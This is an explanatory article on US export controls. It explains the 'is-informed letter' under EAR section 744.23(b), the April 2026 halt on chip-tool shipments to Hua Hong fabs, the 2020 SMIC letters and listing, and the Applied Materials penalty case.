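# Export control by letter: the legal instrument behind the April 2026 halt on chip-tool shipments to Hua Hong

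## Export licenses, chip factories and the agency that sends the letters

In April 2026 the US Department of Commerce sent letters telling several makers of chip-manufacturing equipment to halt certain shipments to two factories of Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, which makes chips to other companies' designs. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported the letters on April 28, citing two people familiar with the matter. Her sources believed that the American companies Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were among the recipients. The department published no rule, added no company to a blacklist and did not release the letters. Export lawyers call such a notice an "is-informed letter" because the government uses it to inform one company that it now needs a license for specified exports or activities.

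### The agency and its rulebook

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of civilian and "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. The State Department licenses most weapons exports, and the Treasury administers economic sanctions. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) describes this division of labor in a report for the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. It dates the separation of export control from export promotion to 1985, when the Reagan administration took licensing and enforcement away from the Commerce office that helped American companies sell abroad.

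The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Nearly all goods of US origin are "subject to the EAR", as are some foreign-made goods, such as those that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts or are produced directly from specified American technology. BIS's *Part 730*, the general introduction to the EAR, says that "a relatively small percentage" of exports require a license application.

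Some products need a license because of their technical characteristics. BIS sets out technical parameters for these products in the Commerce Control List, where the exporter looks up the product and then checks the country of destination. Other license requirements depend on who will receive the item or what they will do with it. An end-use control, which depends on the intended use, can require a license for a machine whose specifications alone would not require one. This matters for chip tools because the same machine can often serve an old production line or a new one.

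BIS concedes in Part 730 that some readers will find the length of the EAR intimidating, but argues that precise parameters let exporters work out their own obligations, while broader criteria would leave them dependent on officials' interpretations. With an is-informed letter, however, the officials make the judgment first, and the exporter learns of it from the letter.

The legal authority for these controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its predecessor, a 1979 law, lapsed repeatedly, and apart from one ten-month renewal, presidents kept the EAR in force from 1994 to 2018 under emergency powers. The 2018 Act has no expiry date. It directs the Commerce Secretary to keep a list of controlled items and another of foreign persons and end uses that threaten US security or foreign policy, and to require licenses. It also directs the Secretary to set up processes for telling people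 that they need a license, either by individual notice or by amending a regulation. Letters to single companies therefore have an express basis in the statute.

### How a license requirement becomes a ban

A license is BIS's permission for an export. The company applies to BIS, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application. They normally have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, the case can go through three interagency committees and then to the President. Fergusson and colleagues put the limit for the whole process, excluding the President's own decision, at 90 days, though time spent on some requests for information doesn't count.

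An applicant's chances depend on the review policy. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each export on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, they start from refusal and the applicant must supply enough justification and evidence to change their minds, according to officials cited in *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. BIS applied the presumption to most license applications under its October 2022 controls on advanced chips and chipmaking for China. It made an exception for chip factories in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries, and reviews those applications case by case. Applications to ship the same machine to a Korean-owned plant and a Chinese-owned plant could therefore have very different chances of approval.

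A license requirement affects an exporter even before BIS decides on the application. The exporter cannot ship while it waits, and its customer has a production schedule to meet and perhaps a Japanese supplier ready to quote. As of 2021, an exporter that shipped without a license risked a civil fine of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, so the fine on a $5 million machine could reach $10 million. A criminal violation carried up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also take away a violator's right to export.

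This is why news reports speak of an order to "halt" shipments even though the legal form is milder. The Reuters report carried by The Standard of Hong Kong describes is-informed letters as a way to impose new licensing requirements on specific companies quickly. The review policy in the April letters is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how close the written terms come to an outright ban.

### Rule, listing and letter

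BIS has three main instruments for imposing a license requirement of this kind, and they differ first of all in whom they bind.

A published rule is an amendment to the EAR that BIS prints in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It binds everyone whose goods or conduct fit the description. BIS can put a rule into force before the public has commented on it by issuing it as an "interim final rule". It did so with the chip controls of October 2022, and again in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which restricts chip exports to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries of concern. Drafting is the slow part. BIS officials told GAO that they began work on the October 2022 rule in spring 2022, and the White House budget office and six other departments reviewed the text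 before it came out.

Once BIS has put a foreign party on the Entity List, every exporter needs a license to send it the items specified in its entry, which also sets the policy for reviewing license applications. The EAR section on the list assigns listing decisions to a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The weak point is that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a listing covers only the parts and subsidiaries of a firm that BIS has named. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 to extend listings to certain affiliates, but suspended it that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027.

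An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it. A competitor without a letter may keep selling the same kind of machine to the same factory unless a rule or a listing restricts the sale. The letter can affect the recipient immediately. Under several end-use sections of the EAR, according to BIS's overview of them, goods already in transit need a license to continue once the agency has informed the exporter.

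### Fabs and what "7-nanometer" means

Chips come from factories called fabs (short for fabrication plants). A fab starts with a polished disc of silicon, called a wafer, and builds the circuits of many chips on it layer by layer. Machines deposit a thin film of material on the wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating, and etching machines then remove material where the pattern has left it exposed. The fab cleans the wafer, measures the result and starts on the next layer. An advanced chip takes many hundreds of steps over months, and a small error in one step can ruin the wafer.

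The industry names each generation of this process, or "node", in nanometers (billionths of a meter). The number was once the size of the smallest key features on the chip. The leading node in 2005 was 65 nanometers, and some manufacturers reached 3 nanometers in 2022. In recent generations, the label no longer matches any real dimension. According to GAO, no industry standard governs how companies assign the labels, or which nodes count as "mature". The actual gain from one node to another therefore has to be measured on the chips themselves. Taken literally, the labels would imply that a feature on a 7-nanometer chip takes up one-sixteenth of the area of its 28-nanometer counterpart. The labels do still indicate the order of the generations. Production at 7 nanometers is several generations newer than at 28 nanometers and packs far more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing,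 into the same space.

AI chips need that density because training or running a large AI model takes enormous numbers of multiplications and additions. A chip that performs many of them at once needs many transistors, each using as little electricity as possible. In the preamble to the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) said smaller nodes concerned it because they allow faster and more efficient operation, greater data storage and greater computational efficiency. Nvidia's A100, one of the first AI chips that BIS restricted that year, is a 7-nanometer product. A manufacturer can recover part of the performance by joining several older chips in one package, as the Congressional Research Service also mentions, but the older chips take more silicon and more power for the same work. Seven nanometers is also close to the most advanced chipmaking in China. Until Hua Hong's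 reported progress, SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, was the only domestic company able to produce at that node.

For logic chips, the kind that compute, US rules define "advanced-node" as roughly the 16/14-nanometer generation or newer, so a 28-nanometer fab falls outside the category and a 7-nanometer fab inside it. Under the EAR section on advanced-node chips, BIS already requires a license for certain items when the exporter has "knowledge" that they are going to a restricted end use. Knowledge here includes awareness of a high probability. But a fab can move to a newer node. Huali Microelectronics, the Hua Hong group's contract chipmaking business, owns one of the two factories in the April letters, Fab 6 in Shanghai. Its website describes Fab 6 as a 28/22-nanometer plant, while Reuters' sources say that Huali is preparing 7-nanometer production there. A toolmaker that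 relied on the website alone might see no reason to apply for a license. A letter from BIS makes the license requirement clear to the toolmaker that receives it.

### The toolmakers

Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA supply different parts of the production line. Lam specializes in etching and deposition machines. Applied Materials makes a wider range, including machines for deposition, etching, polishing and ion implantation (firing charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity). KLA makes inspection and measuring instruments that fabs use to find defects and check that each layer lines up with the one beneath. None of the three makes the lithography machines that project the patterns, which come mainly from ASML in the Netherlands and from Nikon and Canon in Japan.

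The American tools matter even more to a Chinese fab that wants to reach 7 nanometers, because it cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. It must use an older type and split each dense pattern over several exposures. Each extra exposure requires more deposition and etching, and more measurement to keep the exposures aligned, so the fab needs more equipment from Lam, Applied Materials and KLA for each wafer it produces.

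A fab still depends on the manufacturer after it buys a machine. Plasma and corrosive gases wear away the parts inside an etching chamber, so the fab has to replace them regularly. It also relies on the manufacturer's engineers and software to install, tune and repair the machines. A fab that loses this support can keep running for a while with its spare parts and its own staff's skills, but over time more machines stand idle and more chips come out faulty. BIS took account of this in October 2022, when it required Americans to get a license to "support" advanced chip production in China and counted services as support.

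A restriction on American tools hurts a fab less if the fab can buy substitutes elsewhere. Toolmakers outside the United States compete with the three American companies in several of their product lines. Two companies that GAO interviewed said that gaps between US and foreign controls caused more problems for equipment makers than for chip designers, because many of the designers' main competitors are also American and face the same rules.

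## The clause that lets the agency restrict one company by letter

An is-informed letter gets its force from a clause that BIS has written, with small variations, into at least ten sections of part 744 of the EAR. Most of these sections begin by prohibiting any exporter from shipping goods without a license if it knows they are going to a particular end use, such as a missile program. The clause covers exporters who may not know, by letting BIS tell a company that a transaction needs a license because officials see an unacceptable risk.

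The clause for advanced chips and the machines that make them is paragraph (b) of section 744.23. The April 2026 letters may rest on this paragraph, but this is an inference from the fact that it fits a shipment of chip tools to a fab more closely than the other versions of the clause do. CustomsMobile's *Part 744—Control Policy* (2026), an index of the regulations, still listed section 744.23 in July 2026.

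### From weapons programs to chip factories

The clause comes from efforts to stop ordinary goods from reaching weapons programs. Brian Nilsson (2000), an export policy analyst at the Commerce Department, told the history in a speech, *"Catch All" Controls*. In the early 1980s the government began to control otherwise unrestricted goods if they were going to nuclear end uses. Over the following years it freed most exports from licensing. The department processed 175,000 individual licenses in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. Around the time of the Gulf War, American officials discovered that Iraq had used low-level dual-use goods to make missiles and chemical and biological weapons. Requiring licenses for all such goods again would have undone the liberalization, so in 1990 the government instead announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which tied the license requirement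 to the buyer's purpose.

Exporters found the new duty hard to carry out. They needed a license if they knew, or had reason to believe, that a sale would help a weapons program. According to Nilsson, they complained that they didn't know which buyers worried the government, and officials developed the "informed" process in response. It began as a way for an exporter to ask about a proposed sale and get a letter in reply.

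Nilsson also said that the regulations did not codify the process. That cannot be true of the power itself, which was in the EAR by 1997, but he may have meant the interagency review behind the letters.

In *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy*, the Office of Technology Assessment (1994), then an advisory agency of Congress, recorded early complaints from companies that the government had told only some exporters about a bad customer. Those exporters lost the business, while competitors who had not been told kept selling to the same customer. Commerce officials admitted that this sometimes happened and said they would improve matters. The National Association of Manufacturers wanted to replace the whole system with a single published list of every controlled product, country and end user.

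The Office of Technology Assessment saw drawbacks in publishing every name. A listing can reveal how intelligence agencies learned about a buyer, and a listed front company can close and reopen under another name. The suspicion may also be wrong, or the listed firm may demand proof that the government can't give without exposing classified sources. Only some of these concerns apply to Hua Hong. A large, well-known chipmaker can't change its name and disappear, but officials may still want to protect their sources of information about its fabs.

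In February 1997 the government started a public list by issuing an is-informed notice to all exporters under the same clause. *Entity List* (1997), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration, which became BIS in 2002, cited the power to inform exporters "individually or through amendment to the EAR" and stated that they were "hereby informed" of the license requirement. The list had one entry, Ben-Gurion University in Israel, and the requirement applied to computers within a certain speed range.

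The agency, then known as BXA, explained how officials chose names for the list in its annual report for fiscal 1999. An interagency group had 14 days to decide, by majority vote, whether exports to a buyer posed an unacceptable risk. A department that lost the vote could appeal to a higher committee. Section 744.23(b) contains no such procedure. The 2018 Act requires the Commerce Secretary to consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy in carrying out the law, but consultation is a looser check than a vote on each name.

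BIS later extended the clause beyond weapons of mass destruction. It now appears in the sections on military end uses, on microprocessors for foreign militaries and on certain cameras. Another version, in section 744.6, applies to the activities of "US persons", a category that includes American citizens and companies. In a proposed rule on military and intelligence end users, BIS (2024) traced the restrictions on US persons to 1991 and explained that they can apply even when no item subject to the EAR is involved. An American engineer may therefore need a license to help a foreign missile program that uses only foreign parts. In January 2021 BIS also restricted US persons' support for certain military-intelligence services and added a new section on exports to them.

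Section 744.23 followed in October 2022, with the first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking for China. Officials had designed the clause for buyers who hid their purpose, such as a front company buying for a weapons laboratory, but they could now apply it to a large commercial industry whose factories are publicly known.

The clause's wording has changed less since 2001 than its targets have. A 2001 copy of *Part 744* already contains the two forms of notice, the unacceptable-risk test and the two-working-day deadline for confirming an oral notice. In 2001 the clauses on shipments applied to exporters and reexporters, whereas section 744.23(b) applies to "persons" and also covers transfers within a foreign country. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration had to sign each written notice in 2001, but a designee can now sign instead.

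### The wording of section 744.23(b)

The text from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) begins "BIS may inform persons", so the agency decides whether to send a letter. The paragraph sets no conditions under which BIS must send one. Letters do not expire automatically, and the section provides no procedure for contesting them.

BIS can give notice either "individually by specific notice" or by amending the EAR in the Federal Register, and a letter can remain in place without a rule ever following. The 2018 Act's provisions on emerging technologies give informing a person as an example of an interim control, but section 744.23(b) does not limit letters to interim use. The Act, as printed in *Title 50—War and National Defense*, also directs the Secretary to keep the public "appropriately apprised" of changes in policy, regulations and procedures. The word "appropriately" gives BIS a good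 deal of discretion to keep a letter private.

The license requirement applies to "a specific export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)". A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. If a letter covers reexports, a toolmaker still needs a license to supply Shanghai from a warehouse in Singapore, provided the machine is subject to the EAR.

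"A specific export" could strictly mean a single shipment. The 2001 clause on missiles avoided this problem by covering either a specific export or exports of specified items to a certain end user. In practice BIS takes the broader view. *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions* (BIS, 2024) describes letters about "specific items going to specific entities or destinations", which can include a continuing trade.

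The next words, "any item subject to the EAR", matter most for spare parts. A letter can require a license for a valve or a seal even if its technical characteristics alone would not. The words also mean that BIS cannot use a letter to control a foreign-made machine that is otherwise outside US export law. A letter can cover a part that an American toolmaker builds abroad only if the part is already subject to the EAR.

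The shipment must be going "to a certain end-user". This phrase easily fits a letter about two factories of one chipmaker, but is harder to apply to a letter about all customers in a country. However, the 2024 guidance, which covers every version of the clause, allows for letters about destinations.

BIS must also base the letter on an "unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" one of the end uses in paragraph (a). These involve supercomputers, advanced-node chips, certain advanced computing items and chipmaking equipment, mostly in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. "Use in" covers goods that the buyer itself would put to a restricted use. "Diversion to" covers goods that would reach such a use by another route, such as a machine that a fab buys for an older production line and then moves to a newer one.

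Section 744.23 does not define "unacceptable risk". On its face, the test is easier to meet than a knowledge standard, which requires at least awareness of a high probability. BIS could act on a moderate chance of diversion if it thought the consequences serious enough. The test also covers future activity, so it can apply to a fab that is only preparing to make advanced chips. The paragraph does not require BIS to show the recipient its evidence.

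Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give an individual notice, so a warning that an enforcement agent gives on his own initiative does not create a license requirement under this paragraph. If the notice is oral, a signed written notice must follow within two working days. A phone call on a Friday could stop a shipment over the weekend, with the letter not due until Tuesday. The paragraph does not specify what happens to the requirement if the letter is late.

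Under the final sentence, the general prohibition still applies to anyone who has not received a notice. If a customer tells a toolmaker about its new 7-nanometer line, the toolmaker may need a license even if BIS has not written to it.

Press coverage complicates this because, under the EAR, a company can have "knowledge" if it consciously disregards facts it knows or willfully avoids learning them. A toolmaker that has read a newspaper report about letters to its competitors would be unwise to ship to the same fab without asking questions, even though the report is not a notice from BIS.

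### From the letter to the license decision

A toolmaker that receives a letter has to stop the shipments the letter covers. According to BIS guidance, each letter specifies the items or activities that need a license, the policy for reviewing applications and how to apply. The recipient therefore knows how strict the review will be, even when the public does not.

The company then has to find everything the letter covers. Besides unfilled orders for machines, this may include stock in foreign warehouses, spare parts that a subsidiary ships automatically and software that the customer can download. If the letter restricts services, the company also needs to check visits by its engineers. It needs to review sales just outside the letter's scope too. Now that BIS has told the company it sees a risk at this customer, the company would find it harder to plead ignorance if it shipped something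 else that the general prohibition covered.

An export takes place when goods leave the country, so a license requirement imposed while they are at sea may come too late. Section 744.1(b)(2), as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, solves this problem for nine versions of the clause, including those on missiles, military end uses and the activities of US persons, but not for the one in section 744.23(b). An exporter informed under one of the nine "may not proceed any further with the transaction" without a license.

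The list ends with section 744.22, so BIS may have forgotten to update it when it added section 744.23. A company could still argue that the omission has legal effect. If a machine left California for Shanghai the day before the letter arrived, the toolmaker could claim that the export was lawful and complete when the machine left. Its position would be weaker if the machine had gone into stock in Singapore, because sending it on to Shanghai would be a new reexport. BIS could use the letter itself to stop goods in transit, but it would then have to rely on the general wording of section 744.23(b) for the authority. Few toolmakers are likely to make this argument against an agency whose licenses they need for other sales.

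Section 744.23 has a similar gap for license exceptions, which are standing permissions to export without applying for a license if certain conditions are met. Paragraph (c) bars their use under the general prohibition in paragraph (a), apart from a limited set of transactions in advanced computing items and chipmaking equipment, but does not mention letters under paragraph (b). The 2001 sections on missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and US persons were clearer because they barred license exceptions both to the general prohibition and to the requirement imposed by notice.

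This difference gives a toolmaker that receives a chip letter an argument that exceptions remain available, but using one would defeat the letter's purpose. BIS sends the letter because it fears an end use for which paragraph (a) generally allows no exceptions. If the toolmaker knows that the shipment is going to such an end use, paragraph (a) applies in any case. The letter itself or the general limits on exceptions in part 740 of the EAR may also rule one out. A cautious company would ask BIS before relying on an exception for spare parts or software updates.

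If the toolmaker still wants to ship, it applies for a license. Under paragraph (d), officials consider the level of technology, the customers, the compliance plans and "contract sanctity", meaning the weight a contract deserves because it was signed before the restriction. Where the customer is headquartered matters more than any of these. Officials normally start from a presumption of denial if the customer is headquartered in China. They start from a presumption of approval if it is headquartered in the United States or a listed friendly country, unless a company from China or another arms-embargoed country owns a majority of it. In October 2022, BIS offered such companies only case-by-case review.

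A toolmaker with a Chinese customer can avoid the presumption of denial if a foreign-made item performs the same function and doesn't need a license under the section. Suppose Lam Research applies to ship an etching machine and shows that a Japanese company can sell one for the same production step without a US license. Officials must then consider Lam's application case by case, because a refusal might lose Lam the sale without keeping an etching machine out of the fab. They can still refuse if they think the American machine would make a difference.

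This route is loosely worded. The 2018 Act also requires a process for assessing foreign competition, but that process tests whether the foreign product is comparable in quality and available in large enough quantities to make a US control ineffective. The test in section 744.23(d) is only about function, so a slower Japanese machine with a long waiting list might qualify. The substitute must be foreign-made, so a machine that an American competitor builds in California does not qualify, and the route does not help a toolmaker whose complaint is that its American rival has not received a letter.

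It is also unclear how far paragraph (d) binds BIS when it acts by letter. Case-by-case review applies to items "subject to the license requirements of this section", and those requirements should include any that BIS imposes under paragraph (b). But each letter also has its own review policy. If a letter provided for denial in every case, the recipient could cite the regulation and ask for case-by-case review, but section 744.23 has no rule for resolving the conflict.

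### Three softer notices

BIS can also warn a company without imposing a new license requirement. Its July 2024 guidance, written mainly to stop goods from reaching Russia through third countries, describes three such notices alongside the is-informed letter.

| Notice | What BIS tells the recipient | What the recipient has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier list letter | Certain foreign parties have exported to destinations or buyers of concern, or helped others do so | Check its dealings with them for warning signs, or "red flags", and resolve any before shipping |
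| Project Guardian request | It should watch for a particular party or for inquiries about a particular item | Resolve the red flag before shipping; BIS also asks it to refuse or suspend the order and contact an enforcement office |
| Red flag letter | A customer may have illegally passed on the same type of item that the recipient sold it | Investigate further and resolve the red flag before filling an order |
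| Is-informed letter | Stated exports or activities need a license | Apply for a license and wait for approval |

A company that receives one of the three softer notices decides for itself whether to ship. If it investigates the customer and finds evidence that explains the suspicious facts, it can ship and keep a record of its reasons. If it can't resolve the doubt, it should drop the sale or apply for a license. A company that receives an is-informed letter needs a license even if its own inquiries convince it that the customer is harmless.

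Ignoring a softer notice can still lead to a penalty. BIS treats a Project Guardian request or a red flag letter as notice of a high probability that a violation may occur, which is close to the EAR's definition of knowledge. A company that ships anyway may therefore breach one of the general prohibitions, and BIS will count the earlier warning against the company when setting a penalty. BIS counts voluntary cooperation with a Project Guardian request in the company's favor, even in a later, unrelated case.

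These notices work best when the doubt is about where goods will go. A distributor can ask a trading company for delivery records to check whether an electronic part stayed in Turkey. A toolmaker selling to a Chinese fab usually knows where its machine will be installed, but it is harder to know what the fab will make with it in two years. The fab may give honest assurances that are out of date by the time the machine is running. An is-informed letter lets BIS require a license without waiting for the toolmaker to find out what the fab is making.

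### Penalties for ignoring a letter

Violating an is-informed letter has the same consequences as violating any other license requirement in the EAR. The 2018 Act set the fixed civil maximum at $300,000 per violation, and the Commerce Department, which adjusts it for inflation, raised it to $374,474 in January 2025. The alternative maximum is twice the value of the transaction, which is higher for any transaction worth more than about $187,000, including most sales of chipmaking machines. The fixed maximum matters more for spare parts, since a company that sends many small shipments can commit many violations.

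Criminal penalties, including prison, apply only to willful violations. Willfulness is often hard to prove when an exporter has misread a long and technical rule, but much easier when the company had a signed letter stating which shipments needed a license. The law also covers anyone who attempts, conspires in or causes a violation, so a company that has received a letter takes a serious risk if it arranges for a distributor that hasn't received one to make the sale.

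## 2020: letters about SMIC, then an entity listing

BIS wrote to suppliers of SMIC on September 25, 2020, and put SMIC on the Entity List on December 18. Like the Hua Hong letters, the 2020 letters are not public, but BIS described one of them in a 2026 penalty case against Applied Materials, so their legal basis and some of their terms are on record.

### The September letters

BIS relied on section 744.21 of the EAR, which deals with military end uses. Its general prohibition applies to designated goods when the exporter has knowledge that they are going to a military end use or a "military end user" in China and certain other countries. As BIS explained in a December 2020 rule, military end users include armed forces, national police, intelligence services and anyone whose activities are meant to support military end uses. SMIC makes chips for other companies, and a toolmaker might not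 know whether any of them supplied the Chinese military. Paragraph (b) let BIS require a license based only on the risk that the goods would go to a military end use or end user.

Bloomberg and Reuters both saw a letter from BIS about SMIC. BIS wrote that SMIC and its subsidiaries presented "an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military end use", according to Bloomberg's report in Caixin, *U.S. Imposes Restrictions on Exports to China's Top Chipmaker* (2020). Reuters reported in Fox Business' *U.S. tightens exports to China's chipmaker SMIC, citing risk of military use* that suppliers of certain equipment now had to apply for individual licenses.

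This reversed what officials had told exporters earlier that year. According to three people who spoke to Reuters, companies had applied for military end-user licenses to sell to SMIC, and the Commerce Department had replied that they didn't need them.

Between 2016 and 2020, Applied Materials sold SMIC 180 machines for about $1.4 billion and shipped most of them without needing a license, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026). The letter required a license for certain items, including those in category 3B991 of the Commerce Control List, which covers chipmaking equipment not covered by the stricter categories.

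SMIC learned of the letters from the press. It said on Sunday that it had received no official notice, and a spokesperson repeated this on Monday, according to Fortune (2020). The company also denied any relationship with the Chinese military. Patil (2020), in a note for a trade-law firm, also had to rely on a newspaper article for the government's reasoning because the letter was confidential.

### Eighty-four days

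Earlier in September, before the letters went out, the Pentagon had told Reuters that it was working with other agencies to decide whether to add SMIC to the Entity List. On November 12, President Trump prohibited American investment in "Communist Chinese military companies", and the Pentagon soon announced that SMIC was one of them, as Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 60 Companies to Its Entity List Including China's SMIC* (2020) recounts. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December.

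In the meantime, the letters held up shipments. Applied Materials applied for licenses in late 2020 and was still waiting in January 2021, when SMIC was already on the Entity List. The letters served as a stopgap for the machines and suppliers they covered, though only the order of events suggests that BIS planned them as one.

The hold was incomplete because the letters bound only their recipients and covered only certain items. The delay also gave suppliers time to look for another way to fill their orders, and Applied Materials had started planning one that spring.

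### How the departments make a listing

The End-User Review Committee decides on listings. Any department with a seat can propose a name to the chair, a Commerce official, who circulates the proposal to the others. The committee must vote within 30 days unless all members agree to postpone, and a majority is enough to add a name. Under the committee's procedures, published by BIS, a department that disagrees with the result can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board and finally to the President.

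The 30-day limit suggests that the vote on SMIC took up only part of the 84 days, unless the departments postponed it or appealed. The published rule does not include the proposal date or the vote count.

To list a party, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The evidence requirement is stricter than for a letter, because officials must be able to point to facts about the party, while the "unacceptable risk" test for a letter requires no particular kind of evidence. But the grounds for a listing are much wider than military end use. BIS (2008) expanded them in a rule that also gave listed parties an explicit right to ask for removal. The rule that listed SMIC also named a construction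 company for building up disputed outposts in the South China Sea, and the drone maker DJI over human rights abuses.

The committee also chooses the license requirement and the review policy for each entry. Its decision counts as approval by every member department, even those that voted against it, so BIS can publish the entry without another round of interagency review. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from asking for public comments first. The SMIC listing took effect on Friday, December 18, when BIS posted the rule on the Federal Register website for public inspection, according to International Trade Insights' *BIS Adds Over 70 New Companies to the Entity List Including SMIC* (2020). The printed version came out on Tuesday, December 22.

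In that rule, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), BIS gave two reasons for listing SMIC. One was China's doctrine of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian industry and the armed forces share technology. The other was evidence that SMIC had dealings with "entities of concern" in China's military industry. BIS did not name those entities or describe the evidence, so readers could not check the grounds for its decision.

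The committee can also decide that officials should inform a party individually instead of amending the EAR, in which case the chair prepares the is-informed letter. Some letters therefore go through an interagency vote, but the procedures don't require BIS to bring every letter to the committee. It is not public whether the departments voted on the SMIC letters.

Removing a party from the list is harder than adding one because the departments must agree unanimously, so any one of them can block a removal. According to BIS guidance, a listed party can send the chair a written request in English, with reasons. The departments consider it on the same timetable as a proposal to add a name, and the party cannot use the EAR's ordinary appeal procedure against the decision. The rule that added SMIC also removed Ben-Gurion University at the university's request. The university was the list's original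 entry, in February 1997, and had been on it for almost 24 years.

SMIC can make such a request about its listing, but a customer that BIS has named only in letters to its suppliers cannot. The affiliates rule, which BIS has suspended until January 2027, would also let a foreign company that is restricted because listed parties own at least half of it ask BIS to exclude it from their entries. As of December 2024, SMIC's main Beijing company was still on the list. BIS noted this in an order on the engineering company Exyte, whose Chinese business had helped move goods to the SMIC company within China without realizing that it needed a license.

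### What the listing added to the letters

| | Letters of September 25, 2020 | Listing of December 18, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a license | Suppliers that received a letter | Every exporter |
| SMIC companies covered | SMIC and its subsidiaries, according to Bloomberg | SMIC and ten named related companies |
| Goods covered | Certain items subject to the EAR, including category 3B991 | All items subject to the EAR |
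| Stated grounds | Risk of diversion to a military end use | Military-civil fusion and dealings with Chinese military industry |
| Review policy | Not public | Presumption of denial for items "uniquely required" at 10 nanometers and below; case-by-case review for the rest |

The listing covered far more goods than the letters had. Suppliers now needed a license even for parts with no entry on the Commerce Control List, and they could not use license exceptions. But the listing may have covered fewer companies, because it applied only to those BIS had named. Applied Materials kept shipping to SMIC affiliates that were not on the list.

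The two measures also treated goods in transit differently. Under the current EAR, a letter based on the military end-use section stops them. The December rule let shipments continue if they were already aboard a carrier on December 22 and had not needed a license before the rule. This exception therefore did not cover machines that already needed a license because of a September letter.

BIS applied the presumption of denial only to items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nanometers or below, including extreme ultraviolet technology. A Commerce official told reporters that SMIC mostly made older generations of chips and would need an American tool to reach 10 nanometers. The official called the policy a "forward-looking technology redline", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List Including China's SMIC* (2020).

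The word "uniquely" was the problem. The same machine can often serve older and newer production lines, so a toolmaker could argue that it was not uniquely required for advanced chips and belonged under case-by-case review. Lawyers noticed this at once. Miller & Company's *SMIC, DJI and 75 Others Added to Entity List* called the scope of the presumption unclear and warned of a surge in license applications for all other items.

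License applications surged from at least one supplier. BIS had estimated that the whole rule, which added 77 parties, would lead to 150 more applications. Applied Materials alone filed more than 100 for SMIC and its subsidiaries between 2020 and 2022.

SMIC passed the threshold anyway. In its 2026 order, BIS described the company as offering manufacturing processes down to 7 nanometers. SMIC had kept the machines it owned before the listing, and many of those it bought from Applied Materials before 2020 are still running.

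### The Applied Materials settlement

The 2026 case concerned ion implanters, which Applied Materials builds in Gloucester, Massachusetts. BIS charged the company and its South Korean subsidiary with 56 violations. They admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252.5 million. Applied Materials (2026) dated the shipments from November 2020 to July 2022 in its settlement announcement, a period that begins before SMIC was on the Entity List.

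One of the 56 charges is based on the September 2020 letter, and the other 55 on the listing. On or about November 8, 2020, 44 days after the letter and 40 days before the listing, Applied Materials tried to have an implanter worth about $3.9 million sent from South Korea to a SMIC subsidiary in Beijing. BIS had identified the subsidiary in its letter and charged the attempt under section 744.21. The charges based on the listing cover 54 completed shipments between March 2021 and June 2022, worth $118.5 million, and another attempt in July 2022.

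The November charge matters to any company that receives a letter, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforced the license requirement for a date when SMIC was not yet on the Entity List. The charge is easy to miss because BIS summarized the violations in its press release as shipments in 2021 and 2022 to a company on the list.

Applied Materials staff called the Korean route "dual-build". Workers in Gloucester began building an implanter for a particular SMIC order, then sent the unfinished modules and nearly all the remaining parts to South Korea. Staff there completed and tested most of the modules and shipped them to China. The company continued to ship implanters for all other customers from Gloucester.

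The company began discussing this route in spring 2020, in case the government classed SMIC and other customers as military end users and restricted sales to them. Its last unlicensed direct shipment to SMIC left Gloucester on September 21, four days before the letter. The day after the letter arrived, a manager told employees they needed to "go into hyper drive" on South Korea. By January 2021, the license applications were still pending and the concern about delay had become urgent. A manager wrote that SMIC had competitors "knocking on their door" with machines ready to deliver. Losing SMIC's implanter orders would have cost Applied Materials $112 million to $150 million a year, and losing all its business with SMIC would have cost more than $1 billion.

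Applied Materials attributes the violations to a misunderstanding of the regulations. Its trade-compliance group believed that work in South Korea could "substantially transform" an implanter into a foreign-made product outside the EAR. The group drew up a checklist that heavily weighted the hours of labor there. The company's computer system automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff overrode the block when a machine passed the checklist.

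Substantial transformation is a concept from customs law and does not appear in the EAR. BIS reasoned that the implanters were American from the start, because production began in Gloucester for a SMIC order and almost all the parts came from there, and that finishing them in South Korea did not change their origin. The EAR exempts many foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, usually up to 25 percent, but a product must first qualify as foreign-made. BIS limited its reasoning to cases where little or no foreign material is added abroad, so it does not cover a machine that a company builds overseas mainly from foreign parts.

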